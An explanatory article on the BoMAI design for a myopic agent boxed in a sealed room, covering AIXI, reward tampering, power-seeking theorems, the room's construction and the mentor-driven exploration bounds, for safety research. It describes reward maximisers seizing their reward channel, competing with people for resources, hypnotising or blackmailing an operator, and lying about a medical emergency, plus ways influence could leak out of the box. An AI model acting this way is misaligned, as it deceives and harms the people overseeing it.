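# Boxed myopic universal agents and the engineered boundary between agent and world

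## Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a theoretical design for a highly capable learning machine that would have no reason to interfere with anything outside the room it works in. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Theories of ideal agents usually place the agent outside the world it acts on, roughly as a player sits outside a video game. A real machine is a physical object in that world that events can damage, reprogram or feed false inputs. BoMAI keeps the usual theory but changes the machine's surroundings so that the theory's assumption is nearly true.

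### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

In reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives limb movements as an example of actions and camera images as an example of observations. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's job is to collect as much reward as possible, but it isn't told which actions lead to reward, so it has to work that out from earlier turns.

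Cohen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a three-step way to get useful work from a machine. Designers build a reward signal that reflects their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that solving the intended task brings the agent more reward than anything else it could do. The last step fails for very capable agents.

A Bayesian agent learns by updating weights on a class of world-models. Given the history so far and the next action, each world-model assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward. The agent starts with a prior weight on each world-model, and these weights sum to one. After every turn, it multiplies each weight by the probability that world-model gave to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights so they sum to one again. The agent's forecast is the weighted average of the world-models'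 predictions, called the Bayes mixture and written ξ in the literature. For example, if two world-models have equal weights and predict a reward of 1 for some action with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the agent's forecast is 0.7. If the reward arrives, the weights move to about 0.64 and 0.36, and the forecast for the same action rises to about 0.76, provided neither world-model has changed its prediction. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) let a world-model depend on the entire history, so it can be as simple as a coin flip or as elaborate as a simulation of a city.

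A universal agent takes the class of world-models to its limit and considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. The best-known one is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. He writes its choice of action in turn *k* as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes every program that, given the actions *a*, outputs exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count for more. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history. The bracket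 adds up the rewards from now to the end of the agent's life at turn *m*. The alternating maxima and sums describe how the agent plans, by choosing the best action at each future turn and averaging over what the environment might send back.

AIXI cannot be run in practice. Hutter calls it more a theory than an algorithm because it is only limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can converge on AIXI's action but has no general way to determine when it has done so. A scaled-down approximation has learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, expected reward over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more heavily, and notes that the measure is itself uncomputable. Claims that AIXI is optimal also depend on its prior. *Embedded Universal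 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a result of Leike and Hutter about a "dogmatic" prior, which gives high probability to an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from some fixed policy. AIXI with that prior never departs from the policy, so it never learns whether the penalty is real. BoMAI's safety argument also relies on a special prior.

### The boundary in the formula

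In the expression *U*(*q*, *a*₁..*a*ₘ), the environment is a function that takes actions as inputs and returns observations and rewards. Nothing else passes between agent and environment. The maxima and sums that pick the actions are written to the left of *q* and are not part of it. This assumed division between agent and environment is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

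*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it. A candidate program *q* may simulate a desk, a power cable and even the computer on which the agent runs, and it may predict that all rewards stop once that computer breaks. But the formula cannot represent damage that changes how the agent chooses its next action, because it defines every later action as the one that maximizes expected reward. Also, every *q* is computable and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis in AIXI's class can contain AIXI itself.

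Hutter's papers, including *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, use "embedded" to mean only that AIXI is connected to an unknown environment. Later work uses the word for an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, lists the consequences: such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

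When the supervisor of a reward-maximising program is pleased, she types a number, the operating system stores it in the computer's memory, and the program reads it from there as its reward. The program's code, its record of past turns and its current plan sit in the same memory. In the theory, reward comes from across the boundary between agent and world, but in the machine anything with write access to that memory location can change the reward, including the program that is supposed to earn it. The record of past turns can be changed in the same way. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) observes that AIXI is assumed to have a perfect memory, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can modify it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the point to the rule that computes the reward, which is usually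 a computer program whose source code or output an agent might have an incentive to alter.

### Why a reward maximiser would seize its reward

AIXI is also open to this temptation, even though its formula does not represent its own computation, because the keyboard, the cable and the supervisor all lie on the environment's side of the boundary, where AIXI can model them. Cohen and colleagues argue that because the agent weighs every computable hypothesis, its hypotheses include the world-model in which reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That world-model is true, so its weight will probably come to dominate. From then on, planning amounts to a search for the actions after which the right key is pressed most often. The agent can get the key pressed by doing the task, or by taking control of the keyboard and of everyone who might take it back. Where taking control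 is feasible, it yields more reward, because supervisors sometimes withhold reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the designers could not rule this out by giving better feedback. A reward is a message that the world is satisfactory, and no observation can show the agent that it should pursue a satisfactory world rather than the arrival of the message. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera that shows the agent the display. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. A capable agent can test which number the reward follows by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the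 lens. The reward then matches the paper, and from then on the agent plans to maximize the number the camera records.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) calculates when an AIXI-like agent would use a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Let *p* be the probability that such a box exists and r̄ the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent expects without it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least *p*, since it yields 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most *p*·r̄ + (1 − *p*), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when *p* exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 67 per cent for an agent that expects half the maximum reward and about 91 per cent for one that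 expects nine-tenths, and it reaches 100 per cent only for an agent that expects the maximum.

An agent that only fed itself false rewards would be useless, though perhaps harmless. It becomes dangerous when it plans far ahead, because it then gains from anything that makes an interruption to its future rewards less likely. The Conversation's article lists asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference as threats the agent would guard the camera against. More energy can always make the camera a little safer, so the agent competes with people for all of it. Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion by also letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only other program the agent could become sets its reward to zero permanently, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

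Steve Omohundro's Instrumental Convergence Thesis generalises this: an agent with almost any goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which arbitrary goals are easier to achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, proves a version for environments with finitely many states, where optimal policies tend to keep options open and to stay alive. The tendency has exceptions, and the paper's appendix constructs a case in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on the paper's measure) but is not more likely to be optimal, because seeking power can be a detour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal. None of these theorems is specifically about AIXI, but they make it harder to dismiss the keyboard story as a quirk of AIXI's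 formula.

The argument holds only if the agent plans well over a long horizon, taking control is physically possible, and the agent can beat the people who resist. Hutter was undecided in 2012. He guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, since an early death would make its long-term reward small, but he pointed readers to Ring and Orseau and listed threatening the teacher among the behaviours still to be analysed.

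A deeper objection is that an agent need not maximise the reward signal itself. De Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, compares the signal to the image on a retina. The image is evidence about how far away an object is, and reward is evidence about what is valuable, so an agent that knows it has manufactured a reward can discount it as people discount an optical illusion. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent uses its present utility function to score the expected outcome of each plan, so a plan to tamper with that function scores badly. Such agents would escape the argument, but someone would have to specify the value they should be learning about. AIXI is not such an agent, because it maximises the expected sum of the rewards it receives, whatever produced them.

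### Rewriting the theory or building the boundary

One response is to rewrite the theory to remove the boundary between agent and world. Wyeth and Hutter, for example, study a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as data to predict, along with its observations. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from a computational environment that simulates the agent as one of its parts. The alternative is to keep the theory and arrange the world so that the boundary nearly holds.

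BoMAI is the main worked-out example of an engineered boundary between agent and world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, who reads the text it produces and types in its observations and rewards. It works in episodes of a fixed number of turns, and an episode ends if the operator leaves the room. The agent is myopic, meaning it chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode. The intuition is that the agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has given every reward of the episode, so no change to the outside world can raise the reward the agent is working for. An agent that plans with this understanding has no incentive to change the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues call it unambitious. They know of no earlier reinforcement learner that becomes, in the limit, indifferent to power in the outside world.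 Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to run, and the proof that it learns that outside changes cannot raise its reward requires an assumption about its prior. Cohen and colleagues first posted the work in 2019 and presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020. A longer version, published in an information theory journal in 2021, devotes a section to empirical support for the assumption about the prior.

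The value of such a design depends on whether it is a legitimate answer at all and whether it survives leaks, which are influences that cross the wall of the room during an episode. Agents are part of their world whether or not someone builds a room around them, and a critic can fairly say that the room keeps this fact out of the theory without explaining it. As for leaks, the proof assumes a wall that lets nothing through, which no physical wall fully achieves.

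## The sealed room and what it separates

### One episode

Each episode begins only when an operator, alone in the room with the computer, starts it and the door locks. Cohen and colleagues give every episode the same number of timesteps, *m*. In each timestep, the agent's action is text of limited length that appears on a screen. The operator reads it and enters a reply, also of limited length, and a reward between 0 and 1. The reply is the agent's observation. In some episodes another person, the mentor, chooses the agent's text so that the agent can learn from the choices. After *m* exchanges the episode ends and the operator may leave. A time limit prevents an episode from lasting forever.

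The operator can also leave early by pressing a button that opens the door. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by filling each remaining timestep with an empty observation and a reward of 0. Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and the operator gives rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 before pressing the button. The agent's total is then 2.1, where it might have expected about 7, and nothing that happens after the door opens can add to it. Any fixed filler would settle the rewards in time, but 0 is the lowest possible reward, so the agent never gains from an early exit. A filler of 1 would give it a reason to drive the operator out of the room at once.

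The zero rewards distort some answers. Michael Cohen invited criticism of a draft of the design in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Wei Dai asked in a comment what would happen if someone described their symptoms to BoMAI and asked whether they needed emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, giving it would make the operator leave, and the agent would lose the rest of the episode's reward, so it would answer no. Cohen accepted that the design only suits tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving. These include giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not giving a true answer to a hard question.

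Cohen and colleagues want a human operator in the room because nobody knows how to write a program that scores a good argument or a promising research agenda, not as a safety measure. For simpler tasks, an automatic reward-giver would be enough. In the forum discussion, Cohen gave the example of a machine that reads the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, makes the protein, measures how it behaves and sets the reward accordingly. He added that this example is a reason to re-examine whether the box is impermeable.

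### What can affect what

Cohen and colleagues summarise the set-up in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Its main paths are these:

- During episode *i*: action → room, including the operator → observation and reward
- Between episodes: room at the end of episode *i* → outside world → room at the start of episode *i* + 1

Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes, because the operator can leave and return only then. An action in episode 5 can therefore affect the room, the rewards of episode 5, the outside world after the door opens and, through the returning operator, the rewards of episode 6. It cannot affect the rewards of episode 5 by way of the outside world, and those are the only rewards the agent tries to increase during that episode.

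Formally, the graph also means that, given its direct causes, each node is independent of everything it does not influence. So someone who knows the full state of the room can learn nothing more about the next reward from the state of the outside world before the door locked.

The outside world does influence the rewards, because the operator arrives with opinions, a mood and perhaps a problem from work, all of which affect the numbers she enters. This doesn't undermine the argument, because the agent cannot change the outside world during the episode. The agent would have a reason to influence the outside world only if the effects could return to the room before the last reward. Blocking influence in either direction would remove that reason, and Cohen and colleagues design their room to stop the agent's influence from getting out.

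The diagram follows the conventions of Tom Everitt and colleagues. In their terms, it shows no "actionable intervention incentive" on the state of the outside world. An agent has an outside incentive if its world-model gives it a reason to change the outside world to raise the current episode's reward. An agent whose world-model matched the diagram would have no such incentive.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without observing it directly. They argue that even an omniscient BoMAI would keep doing its task, so the design does not depend on keeping the agent ignorant.

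### Why outside power is useless to the agent

The argument has four steps, and each rests on a different kind of premise.

1. *BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward.* This is a premise about the program, which adds up expected rewards as far as the last timestep of the episode and no further. It also requires the computer to run that program unaltered.
2. *BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and leaving ends the episode.* This is a premise about physics: while the door is shut, no influence gets out through the walls.
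3. *By then, the agent has received all of the episode's rewards.* This is a premise about the protocol, which fills the unused timesteps before the door opens. It also requires those rewards to stay as they are afterwards, although they sit in ordinary computer memory.
4. *So no particular change to the outside world is instrumentally useful to the agent.* In the 2021 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues call an act instrumentally useful if it could enable the agent to attain its goal. This step follows from the other three, provided that effects never come before their causes.

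Myopia and the wall are both necessary. Without myopia, the agent could use the last exchanges of episode 5 to persuade the operator to find a more generous replacement, then collect the benefit in episode 6. The wall would not prevent this, because the operator would carry out the plan after the door opened and they left the room.

AI safety via debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, illustrates what can go wrong without the sealed room. Two AI agents argue over a yes-or-no question in front of a human judge. One earns a reward if the judge decides "yes", the other if the judge decides "no". Each agent may care only about that verdict. Even so, Cohen argued in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that either debater has an incentive to get the judge to build another AI that takes over the world, replaces the judge and settles the debate in that debater's favour.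 The 2021 paper proposes putting both agents and the judge in a sealed room and having both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

BoMAI still affects the outside world, because the operator eventually leaves with whatever she has read, and the machine would be useless otherwise. But the agent has no reason to prefer one outside result to another. It can still seek power inside the room. When Dai asked whether the agent would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, Cohen said yes. One commenter gave a probability above 0.9 that, with enough answers of sufficient length, the best strategy would be to hypnotise the operator or persuade her of a world view that favours generosity to the AI. The operator might then spread that world view outside, even though the agent never aimed at this. Cohen was less worried because he thought an outcome as surprising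 as a catastrophe was unlikely unless something was optimising for it. He also suggested dividing the room in half and adding a second operator, who would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and whose only power would be to end the episode.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards, and since it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing once she leaves. This works well against an open threat, but it is weaker if the agent has already talked her into something without her realising it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that she might unknowingly act on its behalf.

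### How to build the room

The physical premise is the most demanding one, and an appendix to the 2019 paper proposes a way to meet it. Cohen and colleagues think the construction is elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. From the inside outwards, it consists of:

- a glass box that contains the operator, her clothes and nothing else
- a layer of near-vacuum
- a concrete box, with the computer in its inner wall
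- another layer of near-vacuum
- another concrete box, with a Faraday cage (a conducting shell that blocks electromagnetic radiation) around it

Airtight doors lead through each layer. The operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot take the computer apart.

The operator types observations and rewards by blocking laser beams instead of pressing keys. The lasers are on the wall of the inner concrete box and shine through the glass. Another laser serves as the door button. When she blocks it, air fills the two vacuum layers and the doors unlock.

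Pressure sensors monitor both vacuums. If the pressure in either rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Opening the door properly disarms the explosives first. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's occupational risk much lower than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

Their case for the room rests on three physical assumptions:

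1. Information can only travel through space as matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only her body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control her emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

From these they argue that a suitable room can prevent the operator from sending more than X bits of information to the outside world during an episode, where X is a threshold the builder chooses. It makes sense to treat the operator as the possible sender because the agent's text reaches only her, and she may by then be acting under its influence.

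Matter waves are the hardest case, because something solid has to hold the glass box up unless the whole apparatus is in orbit. The operator cannot set off a nuclear reaction, so there is a modest limit to the energy she can release in one episode. Waves of very high frequency need more energy than that, and waves of very low frequency cannot carry much information in the time available. That leaves a finite band of frequencies to deal with. The band also covers signals such as a few isolated knocks or a precise amount of heat sent through the support.

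The part of the support next to the glass box weakens signals in this band, for example by detecting a sound wave at one point and producing an opposite wave further along to cancel it. The part next to the concrete adds enough random noise to mask whatever remains. Cohen and colleagues call weakening the signal an interesting engineering problem and do not claim to solve it rigorously.

A standard result, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, helps to explain why limits on energy and bandwidth, together with added noise, would cap the information. In its simplest form, the most that a noisy channel can carry in time *T* is

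$$X = T\,B\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)\ \text{bits,}$$

where *B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. To take made-up figures, an episode of one hour, a band of 1,000 hertz and noise a million times as strong as the signal give about 5 bits, enough to pick out one of roughly 32 messages. More noise lowers the cap but never brings it to zero, so even on paper the design falls slightly short of the second step's premise.

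The remaining channels are esoteric, and Cohen and colleagues include them for completeness. The Faraday cage stops electromagnetic radiation at the relevant frequencies. A packet of matter would have to break the glass, which would raise the pressure and set off the explosives. The operator could in theory signal by moving to block neutrinos, subatomic particles that pass through almost everything, but a typical person blocks only one every few years. She would block muons more readily, so the builders could cover the outer wall with lead or assume that nobody is setting up muon detectors nearby. The gravitational waves from her movements are far too weak to detect with any known material.

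### Two boundaries, with the operator between them

The design has two boundaries that are easy to confuse. The boundary around the computer prevents anything except typed text and rewards from altering the agent's program, its record of the past or its planning. The boundary around the room prevents the outside world from affecting the episode's rewards. The operator is inside the room but outside the computer, so she is part of the agent's environment, as AIXI's supervisor is.

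The theory of ideal agents assumes only the boundary around the computer. Cohen and colleagues write a world-model as

$$\nu:\mathcal{H}^*\times\mathcal{A}\rightsquigarrow\mathcal{O}\times\mathcal{R},$$

with the history and the next action to the left of the arrow and the next observation and reward to the right. As in AIXI's formula, there is no place here for an event that rewrites the agent's program. Cohen and colleagues state openly that their safety proof assumes an untampered computer, and they remark that all results in computer science do the same. That is true, but the assumption is under more strain here than usual. A program that sorts a list has no reason to get anyone to open the computer's case, while BoMAI exchanges messages with a person who is looking at its screen.

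AIXI's formula has a single environment, with no boundary between the supervisor's keyboard and the rest of the planet. The room adds a boundary that divides the environment into a part the agent can use to change the current episode's rewards and a part it cannot.

The idea of confining an AI predates BoMAI, and Cohen and colleagues credit earlier work on an "Oracle AI" by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. BoMAI's operator stays inside the box until the episode ends, whereas in the usual picture of a boxed AI, the person who reads the output sits outside and can act on it immediately.

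Either boundary can fail while the other holds. Suppose the operator smuggles in a telephone. The boundary around the computer is intact, so the program runs as written and the theory still describes the agent correctly. But the agent can now persuade her to call someone who will bribe or threaten her into entering a reward of 1 for the rest of the episode, so it has a use for outside power, as AIXI does. Now suppose the room lets nothing out, but the operator can type a string that exploits a software bug and overwrites the planning code. A program that planned for one episode may now plan for a thousand, and the four-step argument no longer applies to it.

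Most parts of the design help to maintain both boundaries:

| Part of the design | Effect on the boundary around the computer | Effect on the boundary around the room |
|---|---|---|
| Glass box and laser keyboard | The operator can enter text and rewards but cannot touch the hardware | She has no equipment with which to send a signal |
| Formally verified operating system with no network connection | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification makes it harder for typed text to alter the program | The agent cannot send messages over a network |
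| Vacuum layers, concrete and Faraday cage | People outside cannot easily reach the machine during an episode | Sound, matter and radio waves carry little or nothing out |
| Pressure sensors and explosives | Breaking the glass to get at the computer erases its memory | Matter that escapes through the glass destroys the structure |

The boundary around the room only has to hold during an episode, and it disappears by design whenever the operator leaves, but the boundary around the computer has to hold between episodes as well. The agent's program and its record of past rewards stay in the machine, and the operator, or anyone she has spoken to, can come back with tools. Most of the physical protection is gone by then, because a proper exit disarms the explosives, fills the vacuum layers and unlocks the doors.

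## How the agent learns and plans

The room makes outside power useless only to a program that plans for the current episode and no further. BoMAI's program goes through the same steps in every episode:

1. It uses everything that happened in earlier episodes to update its weights on world-models.
2. It selects the world-model with the highest weight.
3. It estimates how much it would learn if the mentor chose the actions, and turns that estimate into a probability. With that probability, the mentor takes over for the whole episode.
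4. Otherwise, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward for the episode, according to the selected world-model.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this program eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of calling on the mentor shrinks to zero.

### One world-model at a time

BoMAI updates its weights on world-models like any other Bayesian agent. Its prior penalises world-models for the memory they use during an episode, which matters for safety but not for the results below. If *w*(ν) is the prior weight on a world-model ν from a class 𝓜, its weight after a history *h* is

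$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu^\pi(h)}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}^\pi(h)}$$

Here π is a policy, a rule that gives the next action (or probabilities for it) after any history. *P* is the probability of the whole history when π chooses the actions and ν produces the observations and rewards. The choice of π does not affect the result, because the action probabilities appear in every term of the fraction and cancel. Only observations and rewards change the weights, so the agent learns about the world from its own episodes as well as from the mentor's.

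At the start of episode *i*, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior weight (the MAP model), written ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾, and plans as if it were certainly true until the episode ends. AIXI instead plans with the weighted average of all its hypotheses. Suppose three world-models have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first predicts a reward of 1 for some answer while the other two predict 0. The weighted average is 0.4, but BoMAI expects a reward of 1 because it uses only the first model.

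BoMAI plans with a single world-model, which makes it less cautious than an agent that hedges across several. But an average over world-models would always include some in which outside power is useful, however small their weights. With a single world-model, Cohen and colleagues can ask whether that one gives the agent an incentive to seek outside power.

### Planning for one episode

The agent's myopia is in its value function, which gives the expected reward from timestep *j* to the end of episode *i*:

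$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[\,r_{(i,j)}+r_{(i,j+1)}+\cdots+r_{(i,m-1)}\ \big|\ h\,\big]$$

Here *h* is everything that happened before timestep *j* of episode *i*. Timesteps run from 0 to *m* − 1, so the sum ends with the episode. Each reward is at most 1, so no plan can have a value greater than *m*.

When the mentor doesn't take over, the agent follows π\*, the policy that maximises this value under ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾. The policy covers the whole episode and includes a response to every reply the operator might type. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, and if several are optimal, the agent can follow any of them.

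Although the agent is myopic, it keeps the full history of past episodes, and Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the environment resets between episodes. They suggest asking BoMAI to outline a screenplay in one episode and write it section by section in later ones. The agent can use the outline in those later episodes to please the operator, but when it writes the outline, it gives no weight to whether it will help earn reward later.

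### When the mentor takes over

An agent that always follows its best current plan may never discover a better one, so it also has to explore. Many reinforcement learners do this by occasionally acting at random. Cohen and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule of exploration is not enough when the environment can change. If the schedule has almost run out by the time a new operator with different tastes arrives, the agent may explore too little to learn what the new operator rewards.

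How much BoMAI explores depends on how much it still expects to learn. It has beliefs about the mentor as well as the world, and assigns a prior weight to each policy the mentor might be following, drawn from a class 𝓟. It updates these weights only after episodes in which the mentor chose the actions, since only those show what the mentor does. The weight on a pair (ν, π) is the weight on the world-model ν multiplied by the weight on the mentor policy π.

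At the start of an episode, the agent considers every way the episode could go with the mentor in charge. For each one, it works out its new weights and compares them with its present ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average over all these possible episodes is the expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi}w_{\text{new}}(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w_{\text{new}}(\nu,\pi)}{w_{\text{old}}(\nu,\pi)}\right]$$

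The agent takes this average with its own current beliefs, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. The mentor then takes over with probability

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\},$$

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose. The gain includes what the agent would learn about the mentor, so it may hand over an episode simply because it cannot yet predict what the mentor would do.

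During an exploratory episode, the mentor can read the full history and submits actions, which the computer carries out. In the 2019 version of the design, the mentor also sits in a sealed room and can leave only when the operator does, because the mentor would otherwise be an obvious route out of the box.

The mentor is human because exploration can be fatal. Michael Cohen worries that an agent that explored to satisfy its own curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check that this did not earn reward. More generally, it would keep testing computable policies, including those of other powerful AI systems, until one destroyed it. A sensible person would not try most of these policies. But because the agent depends on the mentor's judgement, it may never test good actions that the mentor would not think of.

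### A worked example

Suppose each episode has one timestep and the agent can give one of two answers. The cautious answer always earns 0.6. The bold answer earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An optimistic world-model gives the bold answer a 0.9 probability of success, and a pessimistic one gives it 0.1. The two models start with equal weights. The agent already knows that the mentor always gives the bold answer, so it is uncertain only about the world.

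If the mentor gives the bold answer and it succeeds, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The information gained is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\ \text{bits.}$$

A failure would move the weights just as far in the other direction, so the expected gain is also about 0.53 bits. If η is 0.5 per bit, the mentor takes over with a probability of about 27 per cent.

After one success, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the optimistic world-model. The agent now expects another success with probability 0.82, from which it would gain only about 0.10 bits of information. A failure, with probability 0.18, would return the weights to equality and yield about 0.74 bits. The expected gain is therefore about 0.21 bits, and the exploration probability falls to about 11 per cent. A second success would reduce it to about 1.5 per cent, while a failure would return it to 27 per cent.

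The example also shows why the agent needs a mentor. Both world-models start with the same weight, so the agent may select the pessimistic one. If it does, it expects the bold answer to earn 0.1, so it gives the cautious answer, earns 0.6 and learns nothing about which world-model is right. Without a mentor, it would do this forever, even if the bold answer would earn 0.9 on average. The mentor has a 27 per cent chance of taking over in each episode, so the bold answer is first tested after about four episodes on average. If it succeeds, the optimistic world-model gains the higher weight and the agent starts giving the bold answer itself.

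### The truth must be among the hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues' results about learning require that the true environment, μ, is in 𝓜 and that the mentor's true policy, πʰ, is in 𝓟. They call this the prior support assumption. In the example, this means one of the two world-models is exactly right. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence.

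Nobody can write down the true environment in advance, so the designers have to make the classes large enough to be confident that they include it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of letting both classes be the set of all computable functions. Classes this large make the algorithm intractable. The rewards depend on the operator, whose opinions depend on events all over the outside world between episodes, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world, alongside a vast number of rival world-models. That world includes the computer BoMAI runs on, which is a further difficulty for an embedded agent.

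The priors must also have finite entropy. The entropy of a prior is the average number of bits the agent would need to identify the right hypothesis, if the prior were correct. An agent whose priors have finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn.

### How often the agent needs the mentor

Theorem 1 (Limited Exploration) puts a limit on the mentor's involvement over the agent's entire life:

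$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2\right]\le\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

Ent(*w*) is the entropy of the prior over pairs of world-models and mentor policies. The denominator is the prior weight on the mentor's true policy times the prior weight on the true environment. The expectation on the left uses the true probabilities, with BoMAI choosing between the mentor and its own plan as described above.

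The proof relies on a limit to the total information the agent can gain. Before a coin toss decides whether the mentor takes over an episode, the agent's expected information gain from that episode is at least *p*_exp × IG, because it gains IG on average if the mentor takes over and never a negative amount otherwise. By definition, *p*_exp is at most η·IG, so IG is at least *p*_exp/η, and the expected gain from each episode is at least *p*_exp²/η. The gains across all episodes cannot add up to more than the entropy of the prior, so the expected sum of *p*_exp² is at most η·Ent(*w*).

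That holds if the agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities. To get a result about the real world, Cohen and colleagues rely on those beliefs being a weighted average that includes the mentor's policy and the true environment, with combined weight *w*(πʰ)·*w*(μ). Dividing by this weight gives the bound. In the worked example, the entropy is 1 bit, the weight on the mentor's policy is 1 and the weight on the true environment is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. For a class that includes every computable world-model, the denominator is tiny, so the bound is enormous.

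Because the squared exploration probabilities have a finite sum, the exploration probability approaches zero with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues say the result essentially means that the expected exploration probability shrinks faster than 1/√*i* in episode *i*, but this is stronger than what they prove. If the probability were 1/*k* in episode 2ᵏ, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero in every other episode, the squares would add up to about 1.64. Yet in episode 1,048,576 (*k* = 20) the probability would be 5 per cent, while 1/√*i* is about 0.1 per cent. The faster decay would follow if the probability never rose, but BoMAI's probability can rise after a surprise, as it does in the worked example.

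The theorem doesn't make the number of mentor episodes finite either. If the mentor took over episode *i* with probability 1/*i*, the squares of these probabilities would again add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would take over infinitely often. These takeovers would be rare, with about 14 expected in the first million episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the theorem does imply that the expected number of mentor episodes among the first *N* is at most √(*NB*), where *B* is the theorem's bound. If *B* is 1, at most 1,000 are expected in the first million.

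Cohen and colleagues need some such limit to answer the obvious objection that, if a human is part of the agent, building an artificial general intelligence requires a general intelligence to begin with. They reply that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, since each needs the mentor less and less. The designers could also dismiss the mentor once satisfied with the agent's performance, but they would then lose the guarantee of further improvement. Relying on people early in training has some practical precedent, since the first expert-level Go and StarCraft agents also learned with human guidance.

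Judging by the bound alone, η should be as small as possible, but a small η delays exploration, so the agent takes longer to match the mentor. Cohen and colleagues have no principled way to settle this trade-off.

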